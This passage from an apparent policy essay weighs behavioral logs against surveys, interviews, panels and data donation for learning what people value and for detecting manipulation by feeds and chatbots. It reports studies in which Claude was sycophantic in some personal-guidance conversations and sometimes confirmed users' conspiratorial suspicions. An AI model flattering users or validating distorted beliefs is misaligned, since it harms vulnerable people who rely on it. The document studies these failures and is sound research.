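Suppose q is 0.8, so she wants to see 5 items. Each of these is worth 2 to her, and every item she sees, wanted or not, takes time that would have been worth 1 to her elsewhere. If p is 0.5, she sees 6 items and her net benefit is 4. If the platform finds more gripping videos and p rises to 0.75, she sees 8 items and her net benefit falls to 2. Her viewing time has risen by a third and her benefit has halved. Once p exceeds about 0.83, visits leave her worse off, and she quits. Until then, a platform that measured only viewing time would have seen steady improvement.

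More viewing can also be good for her. If p stays at 0.5 and the platform raises q to 0.9 by offering more varied videos, she sees 11 items and her net gain is 9. Viewing time alone doesn't show which kind of change has happened.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a small amount of survey data can help. A platform could ask some users how worthwhile their visit was and compare the answers with how long they stayed. If ratings fall as visits get longer, its content probably appeals more to impulse than to what users value. The platform could also suggest a break and see whether people leave at once, which would mean that many of them had stayed only on impulse. Both methods need some behavioral data, but a sample of consenting users would be enough.

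The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is the kind of assumption that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, no amount of observation can justify. The assumption is reasonable in the case of potato chips, but someone who believes on reflection that he should never rest may be better off listening to his impulses.

### Engagement and stated preferences

The gap between what people engage with and what they say they want seems to depend on the subject. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted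 to see tweets like them.

Readers rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a weak but usable guide to what people wanted in general, but it was misleading for politics.

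Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by what each person had said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform might do better, but the result suggests that people's stated preferences have their own biases.

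*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 young Americans who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. The feed they put together for an imaginary person was more reliable than one designed for engagement, and they considered it more satisfying. The study excluded people whose engagement matched their stated preference, so it can't show how common the gap is.

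### What could replace passive logs

A limit on behavioral data would take away records that companies collect cheaply in the background from nearly everyone, including people who would never answer a survey. These records can also reveal preferences that people are unaware of or embarrassed by. But value learning mainly needs evidence of what people endorse on reflection, which behavioral records provide poorly and other sources can supply.

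The simplest alternative to collecting behavioral data is to ask people what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants were interviewed about what they wanted to see, and a program built a feed from their answers. They preferred this feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. Participants who used manual settings instead preferred their own feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time. People may find it easier to explain what they want than to translate it into settings. AI can now conduct interviews on a large scale, and Anthropic has used it to interview 81,000 Claude users.

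Stated values can also be combined with existing systems. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that re-ranks posts by the values people report in a questionnaire. But the posts came from Twitter's engagement-based feed, so the experiment doesn't show that a platform could manage without behavioral data.

An interview can reveal more about someone's weaknesses than a year of clicks, so replacing logs with interviews would not necessarily reduce what a manipulator could learn. The advantage of interviews is that people know what they are revealing and for what purpose. A law could require the company to use the answers only for that purpose.

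Paid panels are another source. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared ways to fit a chatbot to people's preferences. A model trained on feedback from many different people was 1.6 times as likely as the original to be a participant's first choice. A model also fitted to the individual participant was 1.7 times as likely, a difference of borderline statistical significance between the two trained models. Simply adding information about the participant to the model's instructions made people like its answers less than the generic model's. If this holds more widely, a company could get most of the benefit from a varied panel of volunteers, without profiling everyone else.

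However, *PRISM-X* measured which answers people liked, and the experiments with training on ratings showed that people can like answers that are bad for them. A panel meant to teach an AI about people's values should also ask its members weeks later whether the advice turned out well. This is easier with volunteers who have agreed to a follow-up than with anonymous users.

Panels cost much more than logs. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour, plus a $4 bonus, to talk to an AI about their relationships for five days. Sessions averaged 26 minutes and the opening survey took about as long, so the cost was roughly $56 per person, or $11 per conversation. A leading AI company could easily afford thousands of participants at that price, but a university often couldn't.

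In data donation, people give researchers a copy of records that a company already has about them. The GDPR helps by giving people a right to obtain their data. Milli and colleagues similarly had participants install a browser extension that copied their feeds. But volunteers may differ from other users. In that study, 53% of participants were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a national survey.

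### Finding manipulation in real conversations

Logs are much harder to replace when the aim is to detect manipulation, because people who have been deceived often don't know it. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people whether they were manipulated is unreliable, since they may misunderstand what the system did, and the question may prompt them to say yes.

Serious cases are also rare. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them. At that rate, the 4,960 conversations that Akbulut and colleagues paid for would include about four such cases. The rate would probably be higher in conversations about relationships, since about 8% of those carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development.

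The analysis also showed how the harm happens, which helps in preventing it. In the worst cases, Claude tended to confirm what users already suspected, for example that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them, and it rarely invented falsehoods. Other users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and some later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". A survey or laboratory experiment might never have found these patterns.

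Sharma and colleagues did this without reading the conversations. They used Clio, a tool in which Claude reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as how far the user has handed over a moral judgment. The tool then groups similar answers and summarizes each group, and researchers see the summaries and percentages. Claude's ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale more than 95% of the time.

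Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analyzing one conversation at a time. They could detect that someone had asked what to text a girlfriend 50 times in one chat, but not that someone had asked once a day for 50 days. Dependence often develops slowly, so this method probably misses much of it.

A limit on how long companies keep chats would affect some studies more than others. Sharma and colleagues' main sample covered a single week, so a 30-day limit would not have prevented their study. But they also found that, among conversations users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year to late 2025, particularly after May. They don't know why, and a change in which users gave ratings could explain it. To follow such trends under a strict limit, a company could score each month's conversations and keep only the totals, but it could not later ask new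 questions about the conversations it had deleted.

Detection can also lead directly to safer models. In spring 2026, Anthropic sampled a million conversations, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic used the findings to make training data for its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas.

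It is easier to measure how often people discuss politics with a chatbot than how much the chatbot influences them. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used totals that Anthropic publishes by topic and state. Politics made up about 0.5% of American conversations in April and May 2026, and only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% compared with 22 states that voted later. These totals show when a biased chatbot would have the most opportunities to influence users, but they can't show whether Claude's answers favored one side. Free Systems names the quality of the answers as the next thing to study.

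Data donation could fill part of the gap. If 10,000 volunteers each donated 100 conversations, researchers could expect about 760 of the million conversations to carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs, and they could follow each volunteer over time. But someone who believes the government is watching them is unlikely to share their chats with researchers, so the people most at risk might be missing from the data.

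### Access for outside researchers

Anthropic's own studies have an obvious weakness because the company decides what to investigate and what to publish. In a pilot program described in its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic let outside teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, choose their own questions. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations it examined but usually directed the work themselves.

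The teams saw no conversations. They wrote questions, and Anthropic ran the tool and reviewed the results. It removed less than 5% of them, mostly descriptions of how users had evaded its safeguards. The company could ask for changes to protect privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say over what the teams published.

This arrangement makes mistakes hard to catch, since nobody can compare the summaries with the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one each time, however trivial. A study of manipulation could easily exaggerate the danger this way. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by including "none" among the possible ratings.

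To test the privacy protections, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the data it planned to release. They could not identify any users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that this result doesn't rule out an attack in which someone plants many fake conversations to draw out information about a real user. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort.

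The audit left out facts about large groups of anonymous users, which may matter more for manipulation than what it covered. Anthropic's definition of a privacy harm excludes these facts because they are what the research is for, but they are also what someone would need to build a general model of how to influence people. The Oxford team, for instance, is studying how people's feelings vary with Claude's behavior, and has found that they are more positive when Claude is warm. That finding is fairly harmless, but a detailed public account of when people defer to an AI would help a manipulator even if it identified nobody.

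Anthropic can end its program at any time, while the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to apply for data. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to ask a national regulator for non-public data from very large platforms and search engines. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and show that they need it to study risks such as harm to elections or mental health. The company holding the data can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger trade secrets or security, but the regulator decides.

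The Act also requires these services to let researchers study data that are already public. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research. For chatbots, the main gap is that researchers' right to data covers only very large services. They cannot demand the same access to a small companion app, even though its users may be much more dependent on it.

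### Exemptions for safety research

Lawmakers could keep most of these benefits by exempting safety research from limits on data. But companies could describe almost any use of data as research. Under the GDPR, they can often reuse data for scientific research if they take precautions, and the law's explanatory text counts privately funded research and technological development as research. The SECURE Data Act's exemption for product research would be even broader.

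Safety and product development are also hard to separate. Anthropic gave both safety and better coding as reasons for training on more of its users' chats. Its study of personal guidance began as research on users' wellbeing and led to changes in a commercial model. That was a good outcome, but a company could use the same steps to find out which answers make lonely people come back, present the work as research on loneliness, and train its next model to give more of those answers.

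The same tools can help detect manipulation or help carry it out. Sharma and colleagues' method found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. Researchers need this information to check whether Claude treats such people well. A company that attached the same ratings to user accounts would have the kind of list that the data broker Epsilon sold to swindlers.

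A narrow exemption could forbid that. It could let researchers analyze chats but require them to keep the results separate from user accounts, release only totals, and delete the chats by a fixed date. It could also bar using the chats for advertising, increasing engagement, or training. A complete ban on applying the findings would go too far, since it would have prevented Anthropic from making Claude less sycophantic. Lawmakers could instead let companies write new training examples based on what they learned, if they publish which behavior they meant to change and how much it changed. That rule would make it harder to disguise an engagement project, although a company could still lie about its aims.

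Companies could also use a strict privacy law with no research exemption as a respectable excuse to refuse outside studies, most of which platforms already turn down. An exemption that only allowed research would still let companies decide whether to give researchers access. For researchers to find manipulation that a company would prefer to hide, the law would have to require access, as the Digital Services Act does for the largest services.
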